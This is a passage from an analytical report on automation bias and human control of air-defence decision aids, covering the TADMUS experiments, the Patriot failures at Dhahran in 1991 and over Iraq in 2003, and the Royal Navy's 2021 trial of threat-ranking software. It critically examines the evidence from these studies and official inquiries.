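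The communications results are more mixed. Team members had less need to tell each other basic sensor data. The abstract claims significantly fewer communications "to clarify the tactical situation", but the results show no overall difference in clarifying messages. Officers asked less often about speed, altitude, IFF replies and identity. They asked somewhat more often about ambiguous orders, including wrong track numbers, but that increase was not statistically significant. The researchers thought the aid made officers more precise about which track they meant, so colleagues queried unclear references. If so, the aid would have helped with the confusion over tracks that Rogers blamed for his decision.

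The statistical support is weak. For the drop in exchanges of sensor data, Morrison and colleagues report a t statistic (the size of a difference relative to its uncertainty) of 2.16 with 15 degrees of freedom, just above the 2.13 needed for significance at the 5 per cent level. Fifteen degrees of freedom imply sixteen paired comparisons, so the test seems to have counted each team twice. Two results from the same team are not independent, and with one comparison per team, eight in all, the threshold would have been 2.36.

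None of these measures counts shots at neutral aircraft, the mistake the Vincennes crew made. After two test missions with the evidence panel, the officers rated it highly for avoiding such mistakes, but that was only their opinion. The researchers had also predicted that teams with the aid would wait longer before taking provocative steps, such as warning an aircraft or pointing a missile-guidance radar at it. They found no difference in how many tracks the teams warned or illuminated. Some of their experts replied that a commander who understood the situation well might reasonably skip those steps. They may be right, but the same argument could be used to explain away almost any result.

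The experiment compared the whole aid with no aid, so it can't show which panel helped. The researchers also didn't deliberately introduce errors into the aid's assessments, so they didn't learn whether officers would notice a bad one.

### A shorter list of orders

St. John (1998), in *The Impact of a Response Management Tool*, isolated one part of the display. He asked 16 US Navy officers to look at printed images of an air-defence screen and say what they would order. All had stood watch in the combat information centre of an Aegis ship, and the eight more experienced ones had served as tactical action officers or commanding officers. They had 15 seconds for each of eight aircraft, of which five were probably commercial and three probably hostile.

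Every officer saw the same aircraft with three versions of the response manager. The first gave the full list of possible responses, from monitoring and basic defensive steps to aggressive action. The second gave a shortened list. For an aircraft assumed to be commercial, it contained only the five mildest responses. The third gave the full list and used colour to mark the responses that suited the aircraft. St. John told the officers that the lists were only suggestions and that they could order anything or nothing.

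The shortened list led officers to give milder orders towards the assumed commercial aircraft (p = 0.0001). It did not reliably change their orders for the assumed enemy aircraft, although an earlier experiment by St. John and a colleague had found an effect for both. The more experienced officers were as susceptible as the others, and a serving tactical action officer from a modern destroyer showed a strong effect.

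The officers also rated how threatening each aircraft was, and these ratings did not change with the list, even when officers did less in response. St. John concluded that the list worked by directing attention to some responses and away from others. He watched officers run a finger down the list, deciding on each item in turn.

Milder orders suit a real airliner, but if the software had mistaken an attacker for an airliner, the same list could have delayed warnings and preparations. St. John did not test that case, and none of the officers disagreed with his classifications. His result still matters for human authority because the software influenced the officers' orders by leaving options off a list, even though they were fully in the loop.

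The colour-coded list largely removed the problem, since officers who used it gave orders much like those they gave with the plain full list. Seven of the ten officers St. John asked preferred it, three preferred the plain list, and none preferred the shortened one. He left open whether the colours made officers faster or more accurate.

### Following wrong advice

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, 2024). In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as when an officer approves a recommendation to fire at an airliner. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the software gave no alert, as when an officer overlooks a missile that the threat list has left out. In the early TADMUS tests, crews worked without an aid, and most of their mistakes were omissions in the ordinary sense, such as forgetting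 a defensive step. A ranked list with alerts should reduce those mistakes. But officers who rely on the list may stop looking for tracks it misses, and the TADMUS experiment did not test for that.

The opposite failing is algorithm aversion, the rejection of advice that is better than one's own judgement. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the Vincennes as an example, stating that the crew rejected Aegis's correct identification of a civilian airliner. The Navy's investigation does not support that description. Aegis recorded a climb and a civil code, but it did not identify the aircraft for the crew.

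*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on following advice. It surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, Britain, Russia, China and Japan. Participants decided whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they made ten identifications, with 10 seconds for each, or 7 in the harder rounds.

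After answering, most participants received a recommendation and could change their answers. The researchers attributed the advice to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, described as either having "undergone extensive testing and training" or still being tested. They chose at random whether the advice was right. A control group received no advice.

Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice, but this figure understates the advice's influence. There were two possible answers and the advice was right about half the time, so it should have contradicted the participant in about half the rounds. If participants rarely changed an answer that the advice had confirmed, they changed their answer in nearly half of the rounds where it contradicted them.

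Horowitz and Kahn were most interested in how this varied with people's background in AI. They measured familiarity by what people had heard or read about AI, knowledge by a short quiz, and experience by programming and the use of AI applications. These are the estimated chances that a person would change their answer after advice from the algorithm:

| Background in AI | At the lowest level | At the peak | At the highest level |
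|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Combined index | 20% | 25% | 16% |

They interpret the curve as a case of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding. On this view, complete beginners distrust AI, people with some background trust it too much, and people with more background learn when to check its output. The evidence for the most knowledgeable group is weak, though, because only 25 of the 9,016 participants got both quiz questions fully right.

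A bigger problem is that changing an answer can be reasonable. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, when guessing would have given 2.5. Someone who can barely do the task has good reason to accept help from an aid described as extensively tested, so the peak in the table may include much sensible deference. An officer with years of training in identification has less reason to defer, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often a ship's crew would follow bad advice.

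### The West Point comparison

Horowitz and Kahn had defended their use of the general public partly by arguing that it should perform this task much as military personnel would. Kahn and colleagues tested that assumption in a 2026 study. In May 2025 they gave the same experiment to cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. Of the 529 cadets they invited, 236 completed it. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the earlier sample who were similar in age and education.

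The researchers saw reasons why officers might rely on AI more than the public does, because speed matters in war, or less, because they are trained to use such tools carefully. The cadets were less prone to automation bias than the public and better at matching their trust to the advice. The researchers suggest that military education and exposure to AI helped, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it.

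Factors other than training could also explain the difference. West Point selects its students, and the cadets who answered were volunteers. All of them attended an American academy, whereas the comparison group came from nine countries. Horowitz and Kahn had also published their results by June 2023, so the cadets had at least two more years to use chatbots and learn about the mistakes chatbots make. The comparison is good evidence that results from the public do not transfer directly to future officers, but weaker evidence that training made the difference. It is weaker still as evidence about officers who work with a particular weapon every day.

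### Which remedies helped

Showing users the evidence has better support than showing them only a verdict. Hutchins and colleagues cite an experiment by Andre and Wickens in which people understood the state of a system more accurately with a status display than with a command display. Andre and Wickens thought this was because users of a command display had to work backwards from the command to the reasons for it. The TADMUS results also favour showing evidence, but the display used also gave verdicts and prompts.

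The TADMUS officers said the list of evidence helped most when the data conflicted and they had time to use it. The designers expected officers to use the track history and the response manager for decisions that had to be made in several seconds to two minutes.

Another remedy is to display the software's confidence, which the experiments here tested only indirectly. Hutchins and colleagues cite a study by Tolcott and Marvin in which Army intelligence analysts were less likely to stick to their first view when a display explicitly showed uncertainty about enemy positions. Horowitz and Kahn varied what they told people about the aid in general. Describing the algorithm as extensively tested raised the chance that people changed their answer by 1.7 percentage points, and describing a human analyst the same way raised it by 1.6. Making the task harder had about twice as large an effect. A general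 assurance about testing therefore did little to change behaviour. A warning that the software is unsure about a particular track might do more, because the officer would know where to look.

Asking people for their own judgement first is meant to stop the advice from shaping it. Both the public and the cadets had to answer before they saw any advice, so neither study shows what would have happened if the advice had come first. Many participants still abandoned their first answer after seeing the advice.

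Recording an independent judgement first also takes time. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds for their first answer. In the earlier worked example, a ship had as little as 7 seconds to deal with a fast missile after forming a track, so its officers would have no time for this step. They would have had time with Flight 655, which was in the air for 7 minutes. Slow, ambiguous tracks are also the most likely to be airliners, so the step could be compulsory for them and left out for fast missiles.

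In *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, Johnston, Paris and Smith report that training and the TADMUS decision aid had each improved performance in separate experiments. For a final experiment in 1999, the researchers cut the programme's full training from about 12½ hours to 5½. The shortened version consisted of computer lessons on decision-making, a teamwork workshop, and simulated missions that each team replayed and discussed afterwards. They planned to compare eight six-person teams that had the training and the aid with eight that had neither. The trained teams would spend two days on the experiment and the others one, so any advantage might come partly from extra practice.

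That training covered decisions and teamwork but not how the aid itself could fail. A review by Lyell and Coiera suggests why teaching this might matter. According to Kahn and colleagues, the review found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was constantly very accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Instructors could insert wrong advice into exercises, without degrading the ship's own software, and see who catches it. Experience alone may not be enough, since the senior officers in St. John's study followed the shortened list as readily as the junior ones.

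### From the simulator to the ship

Real crews would see wrong advice much less often than the people in these experiments. Suppose an aid misjudges one track in 1,000 and a crew handles 100 tracks in a watch. The crew would see one error every ten watches on average, and a researcher would need about 200 watches to observe 20. Horowitz and Kahn could study wrong advice in a short survey because about half the advice they gave was wrong. If Lyell and Coiera are right, crews are most likely to miss an error after the aid has been right for weeks, and a session of a few hours cannot reproduce that.

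The cadets also had less at stake. They earned bonus points worth 0.1 per cent of their course total, whereas a captain who wrongly rejects a warning may lose the ship. That danger could make officers check more carefully or make them more willing to accept any warning of an attack. The experiments provide no evidence that these effects would cancel out.

None of the participants used a working machine-learning aid. The TADMUS prototype applied preset criteria, the officers in St. John's experiment looked at printed screens, and the "AI algorithm" in the surveys was a label on advice the researchers had written. The surveys therefore measure how people respond to being told that advice comes from AI. They can't show whether people would learn to recognise the kinds of aircraft or weather in which a real classifier tends to fail.

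Showing officers the evidence behind an assessment is the best-supported remedy, but it may also be the hardest to transfer to machine-learning systems. The TADMUS display showed officers the same data that the software had used to reach its assessment. A machine-learning classifier does not automatically list the evidence behind its output. Engineers can add software that explains the output, but the explanation may leave out whatever actually drove it. An officer who checked the explanation carefully could then be reassured by reasons that had little to do with the result.

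## Patriot's software and its crews, 1991 and 2003

Officers tested the TADMUS display for only a few hours, whereas crews of Patriot, the US Army's mobile air-defence missile system, worked with their software day and night in two wars against Iraq. In 1991 an arithmetic error that the crew could not see caused a Patriot battery not to fire at an incoming missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. In 2003 Patriot missiles hit two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. People had the chance to prevent both of those launches, and the inquiries tried to explain why they didn't.

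### Automatic and semi-automatic fire

In the 1991 war, a Patriot battery had one radar, eight launchers and a control station for its crew, according to *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US Congress's auditors, GAO. About six batteries made up a battalion, whose coordination centre connected them to other units and to higher command.

The crew could choose between two firing modes. In semi-automatic mode, the software ranks the threats and an operator must approve each engagement. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, argues that Safeguard's logic suited a nuclear attack, when commanders would accept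 almost any risk, but not the lower airspace where Patriot works, which is crowded with objects that are harder to tell apart.

He also objects that the automatic mode was nearly all or nothing. It gave operators few points at which they could influence an engagement without taking over completely. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it issued guidance against using the mode. That changed with ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to manage each step of an engagement. In both modes, the software classified tracks by criteria that people had programmed, so none of the failures below came from machine learning.

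### The clock at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991 an Iraqi Scud, a short-range ballistic missile, hit an American barracks near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. It killed 28 people and wounded 97, and no battery fired a Patriot at it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*.

After the radar detected an object that looked like a Scud, the software calculated a "range gate", the region of air where the object should appear next. It based this prediction on the object's velocity and the time of the last detection. It then processed only the echoes from inside the gate and treated any object found there as a confirmed Scud. If the gate was in the wrong place, the software lost track of the missile and the battery did not fire.

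The prediction depended on a clock that counted tenths of a second as whole numbers. To get seconds, the software multiplied the count by 0.1. That number has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimals, and the computer's registers held only 24 bits. The computer scientist Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, worked out that the stored value was 0.1 × (1 − 2⁻²⁰), which is too small by about one part in a million. A hundred hours contain 3,600,000 tenths of a second, so the accumulated error was:

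3,600,000 × 0.1 × 2⁻²⁰ ≈ 0.3433 seconds

This agrees with the figure in the GAO report, and the same calculation reproduces the report's time errors for shorter runs. But the report's figures for how far the gate moved imply a Scud speed of about 2,000 metres per second, while its text gives 3,750 miles per hour (1,676 metres per second).

| Hours running | Clock error | Gate shift given by GAO | Gate shift at 1,676 m/s |
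|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0275 s | 55 m | 46 m |
| 20 | 0.0687 s | 137 m | 115 m |
| 48 | 0.1648 s | 330 m | 276 m |
| 100 | 0.3433 s | 687 m | 575 m |

Israeli data had shown that the Patriot radar's range gate shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours of running, and Patriot officials said that the system would lose a Scud at 50 per cent. Because the error grows in proportion to running time, a battery would reach that limit after about 20 hours. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours, which implies a shift of about 250 per cent.

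The rounding error alone should still have been harmless. To predict a missile's movement, the software needed only the time between two radar pulses. If the recorded times of both pulses are too small by one part in a million, so is the difference between them. For pulses one second apart, that would shift a Scud's predicted position by less than two millimetres.

According to Skeel, programmers adapting the old software to fast ballistic missiles added a more accurate way of converting the clock time, but they inserted it in only some of the roughly half a dozen places that needed it. The software therefore combined a time that had the old error with one that did not, and the whole third of a second remained. By his account, this partial correction made a previously negligible error serious. Skeel does not name his source, but the GAO explanation is incomplete without this step.

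This battery's mode, automatic or semi-automatic, made no difference because the system never presented the crew with an engagement to approve or stop. This was an error of omission, but calling it automation bias would be unfair, since the operators could not see that the clock was wrong.

People further from the battery could detect the fault. Israeli commanders had used data recorders on their Patriots, but American commanders had not, because they feared the recorders would shut the system down. The Patriot office in Alabama received the Israeli measurements on 11 February and released corrected software five days later. On 21 February it warned users about "very long run times" but did not tell them how long was too long. Officials assumed that nobody was running one for eight hours or more, and they had not used the Israeli data to calculate when a battery would fail.

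Restarting the computer took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero. If the warning had specified a restart every eight hours, crews could have kept the shift to about 20 per cent. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

### Friendly aircraft in 2003

The Army came out of the 1991 war pleased with Patriot and its automatic mode. Hawley writes that there were also anecdotal reports of batteries nearly firing at friendly aircraft because the system had misclassified or misidentified tracks. In 1992 he wrote a paper warning about the automatic mode, but he could not persuade the people who developed the system and its training. The Army then cut operator training and staffed crews with less experienced people. By 2002 the Army's official guidance made automatic engagement the default, according to Kahn and colleagues in their 2024 study of automation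 bias.

According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the air had "atrophied".

Almost everything in the air over Iraq was friendly. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted nine ballistic missiles that threatened areas under Patriot's protection in 30 days of war. Patriot engaged all nine, with eight successes and one probable success. In that time coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, with about 60 Patriot batteries in operation. Patriot hit two of these aircraft, which is about the number expected if the chance of wrongly engaging a friendly aircraft was one in 20,000 per sortie. A system can therefore correctly hold fire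 on 99.995 per cent of friendly sorties and still make two of its eleven engagements against friendly aircraft.

Three friendly-fire incidents involved Patriot batteries and aircraft. A dash in the table marks a detail that neither the Defense Science Board's public summary nor Hawley gives.

| | British Tornado | US Air Force F-16 | US Navy F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When and where | 23 March (local time), Kuwait | 24 March, near Najaf | 2 April, near Karbala |
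| Patriot's classification | Anti-radiation missile | – | Ballistic missile |
| IFF | No reply; one set of codes missing from the battery | – | – |
| Communications | Radio relay through another battery | – | Battery under orders from its battalion |
| Firing mode | Unclear | Automatic, by one unsourced account | Automatic, with launchers on standby; disputed |
| Who decided | Patriot crew | F-16 pilot, who fired at the battery | Battalion officer, perhaps without meaning to |
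| Time to decide | About one minute | – | – |
| Deaths | Two | None | One |

### The Tornado

The Tornado was returning from a mission over Iraq and had just begun to descend towards its base. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* names its crew as Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British board of inquiry. Patriot's display showed an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at the battery. The Patriot crew's IFF query got no answer. Their rules of engagement allowed them to fire in self-defence, and they did.

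The board traced the wrong label to Patriot's classification criteria. These were meant to cover the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and were so broad that a jet descending to land could match them. The board thought the criteria should have reflected the known threat from Iraq. Aegis crews are supposed to make a similar adjustment when they revise their doctrine statements for a new region.

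IFF should have caught the mistake. The Tornado's ground crew had tested its encrypted transponder before take-off, but the board found no firm evidence that it had answered any query during the flight. The most likely explanation was a power failure that did not trigger a cockpit warning. All coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted mode, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it. The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, though a transponder without power might not have answered in that mode either.

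The battery may have lacked the codes because it was isolated. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board lists "autonomous" operation among the causes, meaning this isolation rather than the automatic firing mode, which would call for a different remedy.

The public record does not settle which firing mode the crew was using. According to the British summary, the crew launched the missile, which suggests semi-automatic mode. Kahn and colleagues write that a person confirmed the engagement in some of the 2003 incidents. Hawley implies that batteries were normally in automatic mode at that point. Either way, the crew had about a minute. The board thought that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, but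 a crew that believes a missile is homing in on its radar has a strong reason not to wait.

The American and British accounts emphasise different causes. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports the finding of US Central Command, which ran the war, that the crew had followed its procedures and that the transponder's failure had led Patriot to misidentify the aircraft. The British board agreed that the crew had obeyed the rules, but it listed the rules among eight contributory factors. The British conclusion is more useful because some transponders were bound to fail in 41,000 sorties, and a system that treats a missing transponder reply as evidence that an aircraft is hostile puts friendly aircraft at risk whenever one fails.

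### The F-16 and the F/A-18

A day later a Patriot battery's radar locked on to an American F-16 south of Najaf, and the pilot fired an anti-radiation missile at the radar. Fox News reported Central Command's statement that the missile had damaged the radar, with no reports of American casualties. The Defense Science Board attributed the attack to a belief that the battery was an enemy missile site.

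StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) adds, without giving a source, that the battery's crew had taken cover from Iraqi mortar fire and left the radar and launcher on automatic. If this is true, nobody was even on the loop, since a person in a shelter can't watch the display or stop a launch. But the pilot made the mistake that damaged the radar, and it was the same kind of mistake that Patriot crews made about aircraft.

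After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. According to Hawley, they left the batteries in automatic mode but had them switch their launchers to standby. The system could then select a target but could not fire until someone made a launcher ready.

On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile. The officer directing the engagement at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but the batteries were still in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The missile track was false, and Hawley writes that it was later attributed to electromagnetic interference with the radar. The interceptor switched on its own seeker as it neared the predicted meeting point, found an F/A-18 there and hit it, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

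The standby rule formally put a human in the loop, because nothing could launch without an order. But the officer who gave that order did not know, or had forgotten, that it was permission to fire. It sounded like an order to prepare, but it had become the final decision because the commanders had added their check to the launchers without changing the engagement logic.

Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites a different account, from a 2019 Center for Naval Analyses report, in which the operator approved Patriot's recommendation to fire without independently checking the information. In both versions, a person's action released the missile and nobody properly checked the track first, but the versions differ on whether that person knew what he was approving. Hawley's is somewhat more credible because it explains the sequence in more detail and he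 led the Army's later work on operator vigilance.

The sources also disagree about what Patriot had detected. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports the military's conclusion that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile. In Hawley's account, the track did not correspond to any object. A working IFF reply might have exposed the mistake if the radar was following the jet, but better transponders would not have helped if the track was false, because there was no aircraft at that position to reply.

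An Army board recommended reprimanding the battalion officer because it judged that he had enough evidence after the launch to abort the engagement. Hawley calls this hindsight bias. He argues that the crews did what the Army had trained them to do, and he doubts that the launch crew knew for certain they had engaged an F/A-18.

### Supervision without the skill to supervise

Some of these weaknesses were known before the war. The Defense Science Board noted that encrypted IFF had performed badly in many training exercises, and it was "puzzled" that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. Hawley writes that operational tests between the two wars had produced some of the same kinds of incident as combat in 2003.

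The Board's second criticism was that Patriot, Navy ships and radar aircraft did not routinely exchange and match their tracks to form a shared air picture, although people tended to assume they did. A battery could be "very much alone". Its closest connection was to its battalion headquarters, and even that link was sometimes weak. The Board also found that Patriot's displays, software and operating rules were designed for a heavy missile attack, in which crews would have to trust the automation, and were poorly suited to a war in which friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one.

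In 2004 the general commanding Fort Bliss, the home of the Army's air-defence school, asked Hawley's laboratory to look into the crews' vigilance. He described the job as almost 24 hours of boredom followed by a minute of panic, and worried about the operators' "absolute trust in automation". After months of interviews and observation, the laboratory recommended that the Army redefine the operators' job so that they really supervised the system, and reconsider how much expertise that job required (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006, *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*).

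They define positive human control as a decision to fire or hold fire that results from "conscious problem solving" rather than from going along with the system's recommendation. By this test, pressing a button does not show that a person was in control. Hawley later observed that officials would say the requirement was met when there was little more than "a warm body" at the console.

The three researchers thought the Army trained people to operate the console but not to fight an air battle. It taught air defence much as it taught setting up a battery, as a series of separate tasks with a standard for each. A trainee could pass every task and still not understand the situation in the air. The Army's own board of inquiry criticised these "rote drills" and called Patriot "too lethal" for crews with so little training.

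Hawley and colleagues cite estimates that a beginner in a complex activity needs 5,000 to 10,000 hours of practice to become an expert, which is at least two years of full-time work. These general figures don't come from Patriot operators, so they are a poor basis for setting the length of a course. The kind of practice probably matters more than the number of hours. The researchers wanted scenarios that each exercise a particular skill, with an expert explaining afterwards why each decision was good or bad. Much of what they saw in Army units was closer to unsupervised play. They also warned against simply adding the 2003 incidents to the old drills, because crews would face different surprises in the next war.

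Hawley had predicted these failures in 1992, so he has some interest in an explanation that supports his prediction. But the British board and the Defense Science Board also found that crews had learned to trust the system, and the Army's board was just as critical of the training. Better training might not have been enough, however. Hawley believes that people are very poor at watching a mostly reliable machine for hours and then stepping in at the right moment. More practice would help them judge a suspicious track, but it would not remove the boredom, and the crew that fired at the Tornado would still have had only a minute to decide.

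### Patriot and Aegis compared

Kahn and colleagues, writing for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compare the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis to show how two services can run similar automation differently. Both systems let a crew identify tracks by hand or automatically, and both can wait for a person to engage or fire by themselves. The Army made automatic fire the default and taught its crews to trust it. The Navy has several qualified sailors work on identifying a track, and they can do this by hand even when the software is set to act alone. Its training material also warns them that parts of Aegis can fail.

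They present this mainly as a difference in policy, but some of the difference they describe is in the software. An Aegis crew can separately switch on rules for sending IFF queries, assigning identities and removing false tracks, while Patriot has a single automatic identification mode. Aegis crews therefore have more of the partial control that Hawley found missing from Patriot. The missions also differed. The Army had sent its batteries to Iraq to stop ballistic missiles, which leave crews less time to respond than most aircraft do.

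The Vincennes counts against the conclusion that the Navy's way is safer, because its crew kept the decision in human hands and still shot down an airliner. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge this and point to the extreme stress of the moment, but the ship's displays and its reorganised crew also contributed. The Navy had one such disaster and the Army had two, in different wars, which is too little evidence to rank the two policies.

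The Navy distrusted its equipment but was still prepared to fire quickly. Kahn and colleagues quote a training manual from 1991, three years after the Vincennes incident. It warns that IFF may be faulty and recommends sending as many aircraft as possible to look at a contact that does not answer. But if time is short, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy." A crew that followed this advice would have had good reason to fire at the Tornado. The two services disagreed about how far to trust their equipment, but both were ready to treat an aircraft that did not answer as hostile when time was short.

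The two cases also differ in what waiting could have achieved. The British board thought a short delay would probably have corrected Patriot's label. Captain Rogers did delay, and in that time his crew wrongly told him the aircraft was descending. Extra time helps only if someone uses it to recheck the evidence and reads it correctly.

### Changes since 2003

The first change came after the loss of the F/A-18, when the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, took away their authority to fire, even in self-defence. A battery now needed permission for each engagement. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for a battery to get permission, so the decision in effect ended Patriot's role in the war. The units did not fire again and, luckily, had no more missiles to stop. In 2017 he wrote that similar restrictions were still in place.

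The Army also increased oversight of the decisions that lead to a launch. By the end of 2004 it was fitting satellite radios to battalion command posts and improving the software that classifies tracks. Instructors began to use incidents like those of 2003 in training and to teach operators how to question the system's classifications. Hawley thought the most important change was the Army's acceptance that Patriot could be wrong. But courses were not much longer, and operators still moved to other jobs before they were fully proficient. The same kinds of incident still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events departed from the script.

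Under a later Army manual, which Brookings quotes, crews may engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, in which a person decides whether to fire. They may use either manual or automatic mode against ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, and they typically use automatic.

This rule might not have saved either aircraft in 2003. Patriot had labelled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile and had reported a ballistic missile where the F/A-18 was flying, and automatic fire remains normal for both classes. Manual mode protects an aircraft only after the software has recognised it as an aircraft. The British board wanted narrower classification criteria, which address the error earlier, when the software classifies the target.

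The Defense Science Board expected Patriot to develop into MEADS, a system the United States was building with European partners, by about 2015. The United States later withdrew. The Army's newer command network is the Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS), which the Pentagon approved for full-rate production in 2023. Before IBCS, a Patriot crew depended mainly on its own radar and launchers. IBCS connects radars and launchers to a common network, so a crew can use a track built from several radars and fire from a launcher elsewhere.

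Such a network directly addresses the isolation of the battery that shot down the Tornado. Other radars might have tracked the jet from Iraq and shown that it was an aircraft returning home, even with a dead transponder. The benefit is less clear for the F/A-18, because two batteries and a command centre were in contact and all of them were wrong. Data from more radars could have revealed that the track was false if those radars detected nothing there. But if interference had affected several of them at once, combining their data might have made the false missile look better confirmed. Even with more radars connected, commanders still have to decide who may approve a launch and when the system may fire automatically.

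## The Royal Navy's 2021 trial of threat-ranking software, and later systems

In 2003, Patriot's software labelled each track but gave crews little help in judging whether the label was right. In May 2021 the Royal Navy tested two decision aids at sea that were meant to speed up such judgements. STARTLE monitors the air picture and alerts operators to possible threats. SYCOIEA (System Coordinating Operational Interaction for Effects Assignment) ranks the threats and recommends a weapon to use against them. The Navy described both as AI and machine learning. It said that SYCOIEA let crews identify missiles and choose a weapon faster than even the most experienced operator could, but it published no measurements to support this.

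### Two ships off the Hebrides

The trial was part of Formidable Shield, a live-fire exercise that NATO navies run every two years. According to the UK government's *Artificial Intelligence used at sea for first time*, ten nations and more than 15 ships took part in 2021. Two British ships carried the aids: HMS Dragon, a Type 45 destroyer, and HMS Lancaster, a Type 23 frigate. A third, HMS Argyll, tested conventional upgrades to its radar and missile software.

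The British company Roke developed STARTLE, and the IT company CGI developed SYCOIEA. Both companies worked with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the Ministry of Defence's research arm. Scott reports in *RN evaluates AI decision aids as part of 'ASD/FS-21'* that the aids ran on computing infrastructure that BAE Systems had installed for the ships' combat systems. The aids could therefore use the ships' own data without a new combat system.

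The Royal Navy tested the aids against live supersonic missiles, and some of the targets flew at twice the speed of sound just above the water, according to its *Navy tests artificial intelligence against supersonic missiles* (2021). STARTLE gave the operators alerts and recommendations as the air picture changed. According to Forces News, SYCOIEA then used STARTLE's data to work out which of the ship's weapons was best placed to stop the threat. The announcements give no further detail about what appeared on the screens.

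They also leave out who had final authority. *Intelligent Ship Phase 2* (Cooke and Tate, 2023), a Dstl summary of later laboratory work, reports that SYCOIEA's operator can "accept or veto" its recommendations, "depending on the automation mode". A mode that requires the operator's acceptance would keep a human in the loop, while one that allows only a veto would leave the human on the loop. Neither the Navy nor Dstl said which mode the ships used in 2021, or whether either ship fired a missile on the software's advice.

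In either mode, the crew had to judge whether the track at the top of the list was hostile and whether the rules of engagement allowed them to fire. They also had to consider information the software might lack, such as a friendly helicopter being about to take off. With a veto, they would have had to do all this before the system acted.

Roke had already announced an earlier sea trial with the Navy in which STARTLE looked for threats in the air and on the surface, so the government's headline description of the 2021 trial as the first use of AI at sea was too broad. Lieutenant Commander Adam Leveridge, Lancaster's weapon engineer officer, said there had been earlier experiments with AI but none against live missiles.

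### The claims of speed

The Royal Navy wrote that SYCOIEA helps a team identify incoming missiles and choose a weapon "more quickly than even the most experienced operator". The UK government wrote that the software "accelerates engagement timelines". Leading Seaman Sean Brooks, who used it aboard Lancaster, said he had identified missile threats faster than usual and had even "outwit[ted] the operations room".

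None of the announcements gives a time in seconds, the number of test runs, a rate of false alerts or missed threats, or a comparison with crews working without the aids. No such results appear to have come out since. Dstl may well have them, because Scott reports that it wanted to evaluate the software's performance and collect live data to improve it. Brooks's remark suggests that some of his colleagues were working without the aids at the time, so a comparison on the same targets might have been possible, but this rests on one sailor's account, which the Navy chose to quote.

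The claim is probably true in a narrow sense, since a computer can rank a few dozen tracks in well under a second. It is harder to know whether the crew reached the right decision sooner. Most of the gain disappears if an officer takes ten seconds to check the software's answer, and skipping the check keeps the gain large but leaves nobody to catch a mistake.

The exercise was also an easy test of identification. The crews knew that missiles were coming, and range staff normally keep civil aircraft out of a live-fire area. The trial could show whether the software detected a fast missile promptly, but little about whether it would rank an airliner as the top threat. A few missile targets would also be too small a sample for a reliable error rate.

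### From track data to a ranked list

The government described SYCOIEA as identifying "the nearest threat", but the nearest track is often not the most dangerous. Threat evaluation usually starts with how close a track will come to the ship and how soon. If a track is at range r, flying at speed v, and its course is at an angle θ to the direct line to the ship, then for a ship that is barely moving:

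closest approach = r sin θ

time to closest approach = (r cos θ) / v

Here are three invented tracks:

| Track | Range | Speed | Angle off the direct line | Closest approach | Time to closest approach | IFF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 km | 200 m/s | 47° | 11 km | 51 s | Civil code |
| B | 25 km | 300 m/s | 1° | 0.4 km | 83 s | No reply |
| C | 40 km | 900 m/s | 1° | 0.7 km | 44 s | No reply |

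Track A is nearest, but it will pass 11 kilometres away. Track C is furthest away but will arrive first. A sensible list puts C first, then B, and either puts A last or omits it.

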